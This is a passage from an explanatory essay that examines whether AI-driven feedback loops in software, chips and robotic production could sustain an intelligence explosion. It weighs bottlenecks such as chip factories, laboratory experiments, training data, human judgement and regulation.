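- In the software loop, AI systems develop better algorithms and training data, which work on existing chips.
- In the chip technology loop, they design better chips and better ways of making them.
- In the production loop, AI systems and robots build more chip factories, along with the power plants and machinery that those factories need.

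Software improvements take hours or months, while new chips and factories take years, so the software loop is likely to speed up first. It is also the only loop that could show that the sufficiency claim is true.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers it about as likely as not that the software loop would accelerate. It argues that software has plenty of room to improve, since by one rough measure language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, a gap of about 17 doublings in efficiency. Data centres can use the same chips for several years, so an explosion that lasted two years might not need any new factories, while one that lasted ten would need them just to replace worn-out equipment.

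Computers could still have an intelligence explosion if the software loop were too weak to cause one alone. In an earlier example, progress slowed when only software or only chips improved, but accelerated when both improved together. The sufficiency claim would then be false, because growth would depend on making new chips. The explosion would also be slower, since every improved chip design would have to go through a factory.

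### Factories that build factories

The production loop needs far more than software, but AI might eventually run it too. At present, a firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output, because people have to operate the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that capable robots would remove this limit because they could mine ore, make parts, assemble more robots and build more factories. It calls this an industrial explosion.

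Robots would probably get cheaper as factories made more of them, as solar panels have. Since 1976, the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold, while the world's installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. On average, the price has fallen about 27% each time capacity doubled.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. The US government publishes tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder used the 2017 tables to calculate how quickly these industries could expand if they also produced their own robot workers. In this calculation, output doubled in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Such an economy could grow much faster than today's because it could reinvest nearly everything it made, whereas Americans consume about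 four-fifths of what they produce. If it reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months.

This growth is exponential, but its rate stays constant because Binder assumes that technology doesn't change and the machines only make more machines of the same kind. Technology would almost certainly improve, as Binder expects, but the calculation doesn't show how much difference that would make.

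Averages for 402 industries can also hide one slow supplier. Chip production couldn't double every year for long unless ASML and the firm that makes mirrors for its lithography machines also doubled their output every year.

Binder argues that if some jobs remained too hard for robots, people could move into them as robots took over the rest. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

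The early stages would be slow. If human-level AI arrived today, Binder expects electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production has doubled about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI, and the current supply of precision gears would limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times what factories make now. If humanoid output doubled every three years, it would take about 28 years to reach ten million a year. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years, which would require far more investment in robotics once AI could do human work.

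### Bacteria have the faster factories

Biology is far ahead of computing at copying hardware. In warm, nutritious broth, the bacterium *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes. Each cell builds another complete cell from simple chemicals, including the machinery to make the next one. A chip factory cannot copy itself, and people need three or four years and a worldwide supply chain to build another.

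If bacteria could keep up this pace, a single cell weighing a trillionth of a gram would become 4,700 tonnes of bacteria in a day. They run out of food long before then, but chip factories could not multiply nearly that fast even with unlimited supplies.

Fast division hasn't produced fast growth in intelligence because the copies are nearly identical. *E. coli* makes roughly one genetic copying error per thousand divisions, and most errors are useless or harmful. Natural selection also favours the bacteria that reproduce best, which aren't necessarily more intelligent. Since 1988 Richard Lenski and colleagues have followed 12 lab populations of *E. coli*. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria typically grew about 70% faster than their ancestor when the two competed. Further gains were slowing by then, and bacteria that grow faster still can't design better bacteria.

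Making a capable person also takes far longer than making enough cells for a human brain. Starting with one cell, 37 doublings produce more than 100 billion, which would take about five weeks at one doubling a day. But the cells also have to become the right kinds of neuron, move to the right places and form connections, and the child then has to learn for two decades. Mature neurons don't divide, and even if they did, the new cells would not automatically have the connections that store what the person has learned.

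A new chip can run a fully trained model immediately, so faster production would matter much more for computers than for brains. If factories could copy themselves as fast as bacteria, the supply of expert AI workers could grow just as fast.

### Proofs and patients

Adding AI workers helps most where they can check their own ideas. In mathematics, a computer can often do the checking. On one day in October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results took an average of about three hours of computing each, and that 42% came with complete proofs that a computer could check. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

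By early December, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

AI can't speed up every part of developing a drug. Researchers might spend four years finding a molecule and testing it on cells and animals, then eight years on trials in people. If AI made the first part instantaneous, development would still take eight years. A trial that measures whether people survive for five years has to last at least five years, however intelligent its designers are.

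AI could still make the trials more productive. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If better predictions raised that share to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many approved drugs, although each drug would take just as long.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar argument about experiments in general. When experiments are scarce, it becomes worth using an enormous amount of AI labour to choose the best ones and analyse the results. Researchers could also run more experiments in parallel, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. Technology as a whole could therefore make a century's progress in a decade even if medicine hardly sped up.

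It estimates that this would take about 1,000 times as much research effort if thinking were all that mattered, and 10,000 times as much to allow for experiments and equipment. But the extra factor of ten is an assumption, and in a field where nothing can substitute for experiments, no amount of thinking would be enough.

There is some evidence that testing is already falling behind. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of this time on more research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports from the same study that AI was less helpful in the laboratory.

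These are the scientists' own impressions, and a longer backlog doesn't mean that science has slowed down, since someone with 50 ideas can probably find a better one to test than someone with five. But Gamble still sees a problem in the gap between what scientists can predict and what they can validate. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) cites Google's Co-Scientist, in which AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. Experts still had to choose which hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

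Experiments in AI software run on computers, so researchers may have to wait for scarce computing power, but not for patients to recover or crops to grow. Chip engineers can simulate a new circuit, but they have to test a new material or printing method in a real factory to learn whether it works reliably.

AI might therefore get much better at improving AI without improving everything else as quickly. Even the mathematical results may take time to have wider effects. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. He expects some uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas, unless people leave the understanding to AI as well.

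### Learning without new human examples

Large language models are first trained on text that people have written, and developers are running out of it. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to have trained on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues think models could get past this limit fairly smoothly by learning from data they generate themselves, in simulations and by acting in the world.

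Self-generated data can also make models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on human text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Errors built up, and the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval buildings with a list of jackrabbits. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) avoided this kind of collapse by keeping the original human text and adding each model's output to it.

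Automatic checking is another solution. Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a model invent programming problems and try to solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. On average, the model did better on mathematics and programming tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. However, it had already learned language and programming from human text. The experiment shows that a model can improve without new human examples, which is easier than starting without any.

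The sufficiency claim requires only the easier version. Developers can keep using text that people have already written, and copying it costs almost nothing. An intelligence explosion that started from human knowledge would still count, as long as people did not have to produce more and more of that knowledge.

### Human judgement and permission

A continuing need for human judgement would be a bigger problem. A person who takes ten minutes to assess each idea can assess 48 in an eight-hour day, whether AI produces 50 or 50,000. Cunningham and colleagues list this as a possible bottleneck in AI research, where models might do most of the work but lack the "taste" to choose good directions.

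Even computer-checked mathematics can require some judgement. The computer confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to check that the statement means the same thing as the original problem. That is usually much quicker than finding the proof. Judging whether a problem is worth solving is harder, and no program can settle this as decisively as it can check a proof.

Scientists still seem to make many of these choices themselves. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it for ideas when exploring a subject, but when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of its responses, and did so more often when a task required more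 expertise. Some of this may be habit or caution, so it doesn't show how well AI would make these choices.

People also control the money, land and permits that AI companies need. Cunningham and colleagues warn that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even if self-sustaining acceleration became technically possible. These constraints affect the production loop more than software, since a company can usually revise its own code without permission but needs approval to build a power station.

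Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not to prevent it. If one country banned the robots, another could allow them and grow much richer, so countries would always be tempted to permit them. This argument is weaker for advanced chips than for industries that a country could build by itself, because so few companies can make the necessary equipment. In 2019 the Dutch government, under pressure from the United States, withheld the licence that ASML needed to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, which had no other supplier.
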